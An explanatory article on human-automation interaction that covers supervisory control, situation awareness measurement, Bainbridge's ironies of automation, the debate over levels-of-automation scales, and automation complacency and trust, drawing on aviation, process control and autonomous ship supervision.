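# Human-automation interaction and levels of autonomy: lessons from aviation and process control for supervising autonomous ships

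## What does an operator do when a machine runs the system?

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people work with machines that do tasks people once did themselves. It is part of human factors, the study of how to fit equipment and jobs to people. Much of the research comes from aircraft cockpits and the control rooms of power stations and chemical plants. More recently, researchers have applied it to the shore centres from which people supervise ships that partly navigate themselves. In each setting, the operator has gone from doing the work by hand to overseeing a machine. The practical worry is what happens when the machine fails, or meets something its designers did not foresee, and the operator has to take over.

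In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Mica Endsley (2018) argues that as a system gains more automation and that automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what matters and less able to take over. She calls this the automation conundrum. How far the evidence supports her is disputed, and understanding the dispute requires knowing what the overseer's job involves.

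### An officer and an autopilot

On a clear day in open water, a single officer on a ship's bridge can set a course and leave the steering to the autopilot. The autopilot repeatedly compares the ship's compass heading with the one the officer ordered and moves the rudder to remove the difference. Engineers call this cycle of measuring and correcting a closed control loop. The officer is outside the loop and does supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system, monitoring it and intervening when needed, instead of operating it by hand.

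The idea of supervisory control owes most to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In his model of the 1970s, a person controls a physical process through a computer (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013, *Human-Automation Interaction Research*). The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize what happened for the manager. The more intelligent the staff, the less the manager has to get involved. Sheridan and Hennessy's examples already included ships, along with aircraft, oil and chemical plants, and undersea mining.

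Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps: plan, instruct, monitor, intervene and learn. The international watchkeeping rules, reprinted as they stood in 2013 in the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), specify most of what these steps involve for a ship's officer. For planning, the master must make sure before departure that the route to the first port is worked out on adequate, up-to-date charts. The officer then verifies each course before using it. Instructing is simply setting that course on the autopilot.

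Monitoring fills most of the watch. The officer checks course, position and speed at frequent intervals, makes sure the autopilot is steering the correct course, tests it manually at least once a watch, and checks that someone is keeping a proper lookout. Intervening means changing to hand steering "in good time" before a hazard develops. Under the same rules, it is "highly dangerous" to let a situation reach the point where an officer without help has to break off the lookout to take emergency action. Learning is the least formal of the five. An officer who found that the current off a headland pushed the ship towards the shore will plan to pass farther out next time.

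These steps happen on different timescales. The supervisor makes small adjustments almost at once, within the monitoring step. An intervention leads back to new instructions after a while, and what the supervisor learns may not change a plan until the next voyage. In a later essay, *Automation*, Sheridan counts six functions because he separates diagnosing a problem from intervening in it. The split is useful because somebody has to work out what is wrong before intervening. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* uses the same point to explain why the operator of a highly automatic system is mainly a monitor, since nobody can decide whether to help the machine without first estimating what state the system is in.

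Regulators have long treated supervising an autopilot as harder in difficult surroundings, even when the autopilot works equally well. A Norwegian regulation of 1999, *Watchkeeping on passenger ships and cargo ships*, let a single officer supervise the automatic steering on suitably equipped ships, except in fog, narrow waters, heavy traffic or other special hazards. In those conditions, the crew had to switch to hand steering or watch the autopilot continuously.

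### Automation and autonomy

Automation is a machine doing a task, or part of one, that a person did or could do. Autonomy is automation that can handle a wide range of conditions without human direction. Many researchers think there is no point where one becomes the other. A simple autopilot holds a heading, even if there is a rock ahead. With a satellite position and a chart, it can follow a route. With radar and a program for the collision rules, it can also keep clear of other ships, at least in the situations its programmers thought of. The ship needs less human direction after each addition, but no single addition changes it from automated to autonomous.

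Endsley treats the difference as a matter of degree on several dimensions. One is robustness, the range of conditions the system can sense, understand and handle. Another is span of control, which runs from one narrow function to most of what the vehicle does. A third is how detailed the operator's commands have to be, since some systems need step-by-step control and others need only a goal. She adds that the level of autonomy for a given task can change over time, so a ship might need almost no direction in mid-ocean but manual steering as it approaches harbour.

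Her slides also contain a table that shows how widely cars called autonomous can differ. It lists the average distance test cars in California drove before the automatic driving disengaged. In 2017 the figure was 5,596 miles for Waymo and 4.5 miles for Mercedes-Benz. The numbers are old, and they are a poor ranking because the companies did not all test on the same roads.

Researchers use "autonomy" and "automation" loosely. In Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), the conundrum begins when designers add "more autonomy" to a system. The slides from a year later make the same claim about adding more automation. Some writers do describe a move from automated to autonomous systems. *Human Automation Teaming* does so, but it also notes that designers making that move have had to add people to oversee brittle or incomplete automation. How much the machine does, and in which conditions, therefore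 matters much more to the operator than the label. Researchers have developed numbered scales of automation to describe this.

### Situation awareness

A supervisor who is not steering still has to know what is going on. This is usually called situation awareness. Endsley's definition, the usual one, has three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next.

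For the officer, perception might be seeing another ship off the starboard bow, taking its compass bearing as 040 degrees and reading its distance on the radar as six miles. Ten minutes later the bearing is still 040 degrees and the distance is four miles. Comprehension is recognizing that a steady bearing and a shrinking distance mean the two ships are on course to collide, even if the autopilot is holding its set course perfectly. Projection is working out that, at two miles every ten minutes, the ships will collide in twenty minutes, and that a turn to starboard would by then bring the officer's ship close to a shoal.

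An operator can perceive a situation correctly and still misunderstand it. The watchkeeping rules require officers to take frequent bearings of approaching ships to detect a risk of collision, but they also warn that the risk sometimes exists even when the bearing is clearly changing, particularly with a very large ship, a tow, or a ship at close range. An officer who knows only the rule of thumb that a changing bearing means no risk would misjudge these cases even with accurate bearings.

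Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, stress that what belongs in situation awareness depends on the operator's goals, so it does not require knowing everything. They also point out that experts pick out the relevant facts faster, but for the same reason can miss a fact that contradicts what they expect. Good awareness, they add, makes a good decision more likely but does not guarantee it. Similarly, a badly informed officer may still avoid a collision because the other ship turns. This is why researchers try to measure awareness separately from results.

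The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley introduced in 1988. While the operator works in a simulator, the experimenter freezes it at a random moment, hides the displays and asks questions at each of the three levels, such as where the nearest ship is, whether it is on a collision course and where it will be in ten minutes. The score is the share of answers that match what was true in the simulation. Writing good questions takes a lot of preparation, because the experimenter has to interview experts and work out what a person in that role needs to know for each decision.

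Freezing the simulation to question operators has two drawbacks. It can't be done on a real ship under way, so the results come mostly from simulators, and the freeze might disturb the situation awareness it is meant to measure. Endsley, in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, tested for this disturbance in two studies and concluded that the questions were not intrusive, but she was testing her own method, which is a reason for some caution. A related technique, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the simulation running, lets operators take each question when they have a moment, and scores how quickly they answer correctly. This is closer to normal work, though operators will tend to take the questions at quiet moments. According to Green and colleagues, meta-analyses by Endsley and by a separate group under Jonathan Bakdash found both techniques reliable and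 about equally good at predicting performance.

Self-ratings are much easier to collect. After a session, operators fill in a questionnaire such as the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, which asks how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much they had to give. But people cannot report what they failed to notice, so an officer who never saw the fishing boat will feel well informed. Operators also answer from memory, and critics say that the questions about attention mostly measure workload. Green and colleagues report that scores on this questionnaire predict performance only weakly and do not predict how well people answer factual questions about the situation. Yet the military field tests they write about rely mostly on surveys for measurement, largely because surveys are easy to run and interrupt nothing. Ratings by an expert observer don't depend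 on the operator's memory, but the observer can see only the operator's actions.

Inference from behaviour has the same limit. A researcher can record how long an operator takes to respond to an important event, how many hazards the operator detects, or where the operator looks, without stopping the work. But if an officer turns late to avoid another ship, the researcher can't tell from the delay whether the officer missed the ship, misjudged its course, or understood the situation and was waiting for a third vessel to pass. A study that asked operators factual questions during a freeze therefore deserves more weight as evidence of what they knew than one that asked them afterwards how aware they had felt.

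### Bainbridge's ironies

In the five-page paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, discussed why the supervisor's job is so hard to do well. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck, and based her argument on other people's studies, not an experiment of her own. Researchers still return to the paper. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) went through case studies from three domains to see where the problems persisted.

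Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable will try to remove them by automating whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about supporting. These tasks nearly always include monitoring the automation and taking over, or calling someone who can, when it goes wrong.

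People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites laboratory work on vigilance going back to Norman Mackworth in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Adding an alarm still leaves somebody having to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. For example, an autopilot that keeps a ship on course by applying a little more rudder every hour hides the growing problem from the operator.

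The company installed the automation because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls such monitoring an impossible task.

Taking over is harder still, because manual skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Operators also lose their knowledge of how the plant behaves, which they acquire by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge mentions a concern, without giving data, that the automated plants of her day relied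 on the skills of operators who had learned by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

Operators also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. She notes that operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. On ships, the watchkeeping rules require a relieving officer to let their eyes adjust to the dark and check the ship's position, course and speed, the traffic and the dangers ahead before taking over. Nobody may hand over the watch while the ship is manoeuvring to avoid a hazard. A person who takes over from failing automation often gets none of that preparation and takes control in the middle of the manoeuvre. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the person needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

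Not all of the evidence in the paper supports this view. Bainbridge reports a pair of experiments in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think. Automation can help in a crisis by taking work off an overloaded operator. Her argument is strongest when the operator has had little to do for a long time.

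Bainbridge suggested that a system should shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, she wanted the response to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. For the cases in between, she recommended that operators practice, either by running the process by hand for a short time each shift or in a simulator. Operators can use a simulator to rehearse only the faults that trainers have thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems might need the largest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

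## What are levels of automation, and do designers find them useful?

Bainbridge complained that operators are left with whatever the designer could not automate. An older idea was to give each part of the work to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues, who were working on air traffic control, listed what each does better. Sheridan's textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* gives some of the entries. According to the list, people are better at storing information for long periods and recalling the parts they need, at inductive reasoning and at judgment. Machines react faster to a control signal, exert large forces more evenly and accurately, and are better at deductive reasoning and at holding information briefly and then erasing it. Some of this is out of date, since computers now keep records for decades and find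 the right one quickly.

A designer who follows the Fitts list gives each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. For example, the machine holds a heading, and the officer decides whether a faint radar echo is a boat or a wave. To do this properly, the designer needs measurements of how well people and machines perform each task under the conditions of the new design. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote Price, who wrote in 1985 that such data did not exist and probably never would. They run experiments in realistic process-control simulators, and they think Price has turned out to be right.

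The Fitts list also leaves out tasks that a person and a machine share, and by the 1970s engineers were building machines for such tasks.

### Ten levels for undersea robots

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report that reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and the arms and sensors on them. Divers were reaching depths at which the work became too dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot that worked alone, so the practical option was to add a modest amount of computer help to a machine that a person controlled.

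A robot arm then under development in the same laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows what this meant. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator moves the arm to the nut and presses a button to record the position. The computer then closes the grip, turns the nut by 180 degrees and pulls. If the arm meets more than a set amount of resistance, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm lets go, returns to the recorded position and turns again. When the nut comes free, the computer gives control back to the operator. Neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes the arm very well, because the operator chose the nut and the computer unscrewed it.

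Sheridan writes in the textbook that the levels were meant to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The original table ran to three pages, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out, and most later writers use a condensed version. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
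2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
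9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and does everything and ignores the person.

The condensed list mixes how much the computer decides with how much it reports. Each step up to level 7 gives the computer more of the decision, but from level 7 to level 9 the computer does the same work and only the amount it reports changes. That amount matters a lot to a supervisor who has to maintain situation awareness, but a designer could vary it at the lower levels too. The list also covers only the choice of an action, leaving out how the computer or the person found out what was going on.

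Sheridan says that the levels in the 1978 report were never meant to guide system design. In 2000 he remarked that the published descriptions "have been taken more seriously than were expected", and Shneiderman (2020) quotes this remark with approval in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*.

### Splitting the work into functions

Later researchers kept the idea of levels but divided the work more finely. Endsley and the engineer David Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), broke a control task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The person, the computer or both can perform each function, and they named ten of the possible combinations. In "batch processing", for example, the person generates and selects the options and the computer carries out the choice. In "decision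 support", the computer also helps to generate the options, but the person still selects. They wanted the scheme to fit many kinds of work, mental as well as physical, and were especially interested in the intermediate levels, which might keep the operator involved.

The scheme that most researchers now use is a year younger. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide automation into four stages, which follow the order in which a person deals with information:

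- gathering information
- analysing it
- choosing an action
- carrying the action out

Each stage has its own level, from manual to fully automatic, and the levels are largely independent. In a hospital, for instance, a computer might make the whole diagnosis and a doctor alone choose the treatment, or the other way round.

On a modern ship's bridge, radar detects and tracks other ships automatically, a computer calculates how close each will come, and the autopilot moves the rudder. The officer still chooses the course. The bridge is therefore highly automated in gathering information, analyzing it and carrying out actions, but manual in choosing them. A designer would learn much less from Sheridan and Verplank's list, which would put the same bridge near level 1 because the computer offers the officer no options.

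The 2000 model also had a more ambitious purpose than the 1978 levels. Parasuraman and colleagues offered it as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, reasoning that automation changes what people do and does not just replace them. Critics later said the model had not given designers the guidance that Parasuraman and colleagues had promised.

### Which system has more automation?

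Four levels for four stages describe a system better than one number does, but they make systems harder to compare. To test whether more automation has some effect, a researcher has to say which of two systems has more. The usual measure is the degree of automation, which combines stages and levels into a single ranking. It depends on three postulates, all of which assume that everything else about the systems is equal:

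- A higher level of automation is more automation.
- A later stage of automation is more automation.
- It follows that a system with higher levels, at more stages, has more automation.

Under the first postulate, a system that suggests one course is more automated than one that lists every possible course, since both automate the choice of an action but a single suggestion leaves the officer less to do. Under the second, a system that chooses the course is more automated than one that only analyses the traffic, even if both work equally independently. The second postulate is more a convention than a discovery, but it fits most of the systems that researchers build, because a machine that chooses actions has usually gathered and analysed the information as well.

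The three postulates produce an ordinal ranking, meaning that they put systems in order without saying how far apart they are. They fail when one system has a high level at an early stage and the other has a low level at a late stage. Take two simple aids for a ship's officer, each of which automates a single stage:

| Aid | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
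|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger ranking | Manual | High | Manual | Manual |
| Manoeuvre list | Manual | Manual | Low | Manual |

With the danger ranking, the officer enters each ship's bearing and distance, and the computer works out which ships threaten a collision and ranks them by urgency, but doesn't advise the officer what to do. With the manoeuvre list, the officer works out the danger, and the computer lists the turns and speed changes that the collision rules allow. The danger ranking has a higher level of automation, but the manoeuvre list automates a later stage, so the first two postulates conflict here.

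Adding up scores does not settle which of the two has more automation, because the result depends on a weight that nobody has a way of measuring. Suppose that manual counts as 0, low as 1 and high as 2. The danger ranking then scores 2 and the manoeuvre list scores 1. But the second postulate holds that a later stage counts for more, so the score for choosing an action must be multiplied by a weight *w* greater than 1. The manoeuvre list then scores *w*, while the danger ranking still scores 2. The danger ranking has more automation if *w* is 1.5, and the manoeuvre list does if *w* is 3. Both values satisfy the postulates. The scoring also depends on the step from manual to low being half the step from manual to high, which nobody has shown.

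Endsley and Kaber's numbered scale has the same problem. At "shared control", the level above batch processing, the computer starts helping to generate options, but the person takes back part of the implementation. One function becomes more automated and another less, so the higher number does not clearly mean more automation.

The experiments that researchers have pooled to study the degree of automation include no such pairs, so the experimenters could rank the systems within each experiment. These ranks can't be compared across experiments, because the second most automated system in an aviation experiment may do much more, or much less, than the second most automated system in a process-control experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about drawing conclusions from such ranks. Researchers also dispute whether the degree of automation predicts how people perform.

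### Two ships at five levels

In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris used a simpler scale of five levels. They called the third and fourth levels "consensual" and "monitored" artificial intelligence, though "consent" and "veto" are plainer names. MITRE, an American research organisation, summarizes the five levels by who suggests, who decides and who acts.

Suppose an officer's ship and another ship, both under engine power, are on crossing courses in clear weather, four miles apart and twenty minutes from a collision. The other ship is to starboard, so the collision rules require the officer's ship to keep out of the way. A turn of 30 degrees to starboard would take it safely behind the other ship. There is a shoal farther to starboard, which the officer's ship will clear if it turns now.

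| Level | Who sees the other ship | Who decides on the turn | Who turns the ship | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Officer | Officer | Officer | The ship holds its course |
| Decision support | Officer and system | Officer, with a suggestion from the system | Officer | The ship holds its course |
| Consent | Officer and system | System, if the officer agrees | System | The ship holds its course |
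| Veto | Officer and system | System, unless the officer objects | System | The ship turns |
| Full automation | System | System | System | The ship turns |

At the manual level, the officer spots the other ship, takes bearings, recognizes the danger, decides to turn 30 degrees and turns the wheel. With decision support, the system also tracks the other ship on radar and displays a suggested turn of 30 degrees. The officer may choose to turn 40 degrees or slow down instead, and still has to steer.

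At the consent level, the system proposes a turn and makes it only if the officer approves by pressing a button. At the veto level, it announces that it will turn in, say, sixty seconds, and does so unless the officer cancels. Under full automation, it turns without any input from the officer, who need not be awake or on board.

The biggest change for safety comes between consent and veto. The machine does the same calculations and steering at both levels, but inattention has different results. If the officer is busy on the radio and misses a request for consent, the ship continues towards the collision, whereas at the veto level it turns and avoids the collision even if the officer misses the announcement.

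Suppose the shoal is missing from the system's chart and the system has chosen a turn that is much too wide. If the officer is distracted, the ship stays on its old course at the consent level, which leaves some time to notice the other ship, but it turns towards the shoal at the veto level. To choose between the two designs, someone has to estimate how often officers will miss a message and how often the system will choose a bad turn. The scale shows that there is a choice to make, but it doesn't provide either estimate.

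The level also leaves out much that would matter to the officer. Sixty seconds may be enough time to veto a turn in open water but far too little in a strait with a dozen ships. The scale does not specify whether the display shows the shoal, or which ships the system took into account. An officer who vetoes the turn is still on a collision course, with a minute less to act, and needs to know whether the system will propose another turn or has left the problem to the officer.

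### What airlines and drillers made of the levels

A working group reporting to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, interviewed airlines for a 2013 report on how pilots use the systems that manage an aircraft's flight path. Several airlines had started with written policies that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. After training and flying with these definitions, they concluded that the hierarchy did not exist and rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination of features suited the situation.

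The problem was that pilots can switch the features on separately. The autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces, the autothrottle sets engine power, the flight director displays steering cues that the pilot can follow by hand, and the flight management system works out the route. Switching each of the four on or off gives sixteen combinations in principle, although a particular aircraft may not allow them all. A pilot who flies by hand with the autothrottle on has more automation in one respect, and less in another, than a pilot who uses the autopilot and sets the power by hand. Ranking those two cockpits by level of automation raises the same difficulty as ranking the danger list against the manoeuvre list.

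Pilots also need to know what to do when the automation confuses them. Some airlines recommended dropping to the lowest level of automation by switching everything off and flying manually until the crew had sorted out the situation. The working group thought this might be too simple. Depending on the aircraft and the situation, it might be better to disconnect the autopilot but leave the automatic control of engine power on, so the crew has less to manage.

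This is good evidence, because the airlines had used the levels in daily operation before they gave them up. But they used them to instruct pilots on equipment that already existed. The FAA group distinguishes a manufacturer's policy for designing a flight deck from an airline's policy for using it, and a scale that fails for the airline could still help the manufacturer. The FAA's 2003 human factors design standard includes a table of levels of automation.

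Engineers who automate oil drilling also saw little use for the levels in design. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, where Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oil-services company Schlumberger, presented Sheridan and Verplank's levels and Endsley and Kaber's. A technical group on drilling automation had been reviewing the idea over its previous five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone present found it useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson, who was in the audience, asked whether he had understood correctly, Chapman replied that the group considered the levels an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" in designing drilling automation.

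A critic's account of one unanswered question at one workshop does not show what engineers in general think of the levels. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that practitioners are split, but they report a similar difficulty from their own work in the process industries. A plant there combines protection systems, controllers, scripts and programs, and assigning one level to the whole combination is largely guesswork.

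### Other ways to describe the work

Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He puts the two on separate axes, so a system can have a lot of both. For example, a surgical robot can let a surgeon make more precise cuts than an unaided hand could. An airbag is highly automatic and leaves no time for human control, while playing the piano takes a lot of control and little automation. A ship could combine high automation with high control by letting an officer draw a new route on the chart, see the predicted path at once and leave the steering to the machine. The second axis is a useful reminder that automation need not reduce control, but Shneiderman gives no method for measuring control, so ranking two similar designs would be at least as hard as with a single scale.

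Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues want designers to start from interdependence, the ways person and machine rely on each other during the work. They complain that most approaches to cooperation between people and robots use levels of autonomy both to judge the machine and to decide who does what. In the crossing encounter, an analysis of interdependence would start with what each side needs from the other. The officer can see a small wooden boat that the radar has missed, so the system needs to let the officer add it. The officer needs to see which ships the system has taken into account before judging its proposed turn. Both needs exist at the decision support, consent and veto levels, and a designer who only picked a level could overlook them.

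This kind of analysis takes more work, and its results are specific to one task. Someone also still has to choose between consent and veto, which determines whether the ship waits for an answer before acting.

### The defence of the levels

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to the dispute. Kaber, who had helped develop the levels and by then also criticized them, wrote the lead paper. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he listed several conceptual objections, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. He still wanted to keep the levels. As Jamieson and Skraaning report his argument, they are handy, they are the best that human factors researchers can offer designers, and nobody should discard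 them without a replacement. He proposed developing more detailed models and testing them in more realistic work.

Jamieson and Skraaning reply that researchers have had 65 years to make the approach work, and that more detail will not help if the concepts are wrong. They also think it can be right to reject a theory before anyone has a better one. While planning highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it. They found nothing useful on either question in the research on levels of automation.

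Endsley replied to Kaber that the level of automation is a key part of designing an autonomous system. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she sets out three design choices: which function to automate, how much to automate it, and when. The level covers only the second. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

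The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels give an intuitive description, but object that it may not stay useful after the conceptual phase of a design. Endsley's three choices also belong mostly to that phase. The evidence from airlines and drilling supports using levels to list the options early, but gives little reason to expect levels to show which option is best.

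Levels have had their greatest success as a vocabulary for cars. The engineering body SAE International defines six:

- **Level 0:** the driver does all the sustained driving.
- **Level 1:** the car controls either steering or speed.
- **Level 2:** the car controls both, and the driver supervises.
- **Level 3:** the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when asked.
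- **Level 4:** the car drives itself in certain conditions and needs no driver to rescue it there.
- **Level 5:** the car drives itself wherever a person could.

The US road safety regulator has adopted these categories, and Kaber cites the SAE scale as evidence that levels are useful. A shared vocabulary has practical value because a lawmaker, an insurer and a buyer can all use "level 2" to mean that the driver still has to watch the road. Regulators have since drawn up categories for autonomous ships, and researchers have proposed scales for AI agents.

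Wide adoption shows that people find the terms convenient, but it doesn't show that they lead to safer designs. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the SAE scale is a negotiated simplification that excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both intervene in how the car moves. A car that brakes by itself to avoid a pedestrian and a car that has no such system can therefore both be at level 0.

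## Why do people lose track of a system that runs itself?

The definition of a level 2 car requires the driver to watch the road, but that does not ensure that drivers can do it. Endsley expects people to fail at overseeing automation "much too often" because they lose situation awareness.

People who have been overseeing a machine take over more slowly, and perform worse, than people who have been doing the task all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Part of Endsley's explanation is that overseers' manual skill has faded, as Bainbridge described. The rest is that they know less about the situation when they take over. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, the slides of a 2000 talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, she gives three ways automation reduces that knowledge: overseers monitor less closely, they get less feedback or a different kind, and they stop working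 through the situation for themselves.

### A wrong turn near Cali

Endsley's slides describe a December 1995 accident involving an American Airlines Boeing 757 that was approaching Cali, Colombia, after leaving Miami an hour and a half late. The crew was highly experienced. The first officer was flying while the captain talked to the controller and programmed the flight management system. The controller, who had no radar, offered a different runway from the one the crew had prepared for. They accepted, so they had to find new charts and reprogram the route during the descent.

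The captain asked to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo. The chart marked Rozo with the letter R, so the crew entered R. In the computer's database, R was Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. According to Endsley, the crew took more than a minute to notice they were off course. They spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened, and turned back towards Cali. The aircraft had been descending the whole time, and it hit a mountain soon after the ground-proximity warning sounded.

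The crew was delayed twice, for different reasons. They were slow to notice the turn because both pilots were busy with something else. After they noticed it, they could still read their heading and altitude, but they did not understand what the automation was doing or how close the mountains were. An off-course alarm might have saved most of the first minute, but it would have done little to help in the minutes that followed.

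Delays add up in the same way on a ship. In the crossing encounter, if the system silently fails to turn the ship, the officer has twenty minutes before a collision. An officer who takes eight minutes to notice the failure and five more to work out which ships matter and where the shoal is has seven minutes left to turn.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count people as out of the loop if they supervise a controller, watch gauges for a fault, or accept and reject what a computer proposes. An officer at the consent level does the last of these. By their definition, the officer can therefore be out of the loop even if the ship never turns without the officer's approval.

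### Why overseers stop checking

Bainbridge attributed poor monitoring to the limits of vigilance. Another explanation is complacency, where people could keep watching but don't because they believe the machine is working properly. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, quotes a definition from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots voluntarily report incidents. By that definition, complacency rests on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

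*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at either a high or a low level for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

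After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were detecting far fewer of the routine's failures than those with varying reliability. This suggests that people stop checking a machine once its behaviour no longer surprises them, whether it is very reliable or consistently bad. The result does not show that more reliable automation makes people worse monitors, because the comparison was between constant and varying reliability, and the constant group included people whose routine was consistently bad.

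The experimenters also had people do the monitoring with no other task. They then detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. People missed failures when they also had to handle tracking and fuel management, because they took attention away from the task that seemed to be running itself. "Complacency" is a rather harsh word for this, since anyone with three jobs and limited time would do something similar, and it would usually be the right decision.

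Jones and Endsley analysed 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992 in the pilots' reporting system. In Gawron's summary, failure to monitor was the most common awareness error, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, smaller category. Pilots chose which incidents to report and wrote the reports afterwards, so the proportions are weak evidence, but one would also expect distraction from the experiment's results.

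Some researchers have tried to identify complacent people in advance. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire of 20 statements, one of which is that people save time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers. In 2001 Prinzel and colleagues gave it to 40 students, who then monitored an automated system while managing fuel and tracking by hand. Those with high complacency scores did worse at monitoring, but they also did worse at tracking, which involved no automation. Complacency scores also had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, which means the two questionnaires share about half their variance. The complacency scale may simply identify inattentive people, whether or not they trust machines.

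### Trust

Complacency usually comes from too much trust. Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the rejection of helpful automation "disuse". Trust doesn't simply follow reliability, so people sometimes rely on a machine when it fails or reject it when it works.

Riley's own experiments suggest that it is less orderly than that. Students had to sort characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on a target, and they could hand the sorting to an automated aid that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. At first, only 35% of them used the aid under normal conditions and 50% under high workload, but the proportion using it did not fall after it failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third of them kept using the aid the whole time it was failing.

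Endsley lists many factors that affect trust, including how reliable the system is, how reliable people believe it to be, how recently it failed, and whether they can understand and predict it. People who are confident in their own ability at the task trust the machine less. Time pressure and other work also matter, because doing the job by hand takes effort. She wants calibrated trust, which rises and falls with what the system can do in the present situation. An officer might reasonably trust a collision-avoidance system in open water and distrust it among small wooden boats that the radar tends to miss.

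To calibrate trust in this way, an overseer has to know whether the system is working, whether its data are good and whether it is still within the conditions its designers planned for. This knowledge is part of situation awareness. An officer who trusts the system too much looks at it less, and so doesn't see the evidence that would correct that trust.

Much of the recent evidence on monitoring comes from cars. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared manual driving with level 2 automation. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as texting or using the radio.

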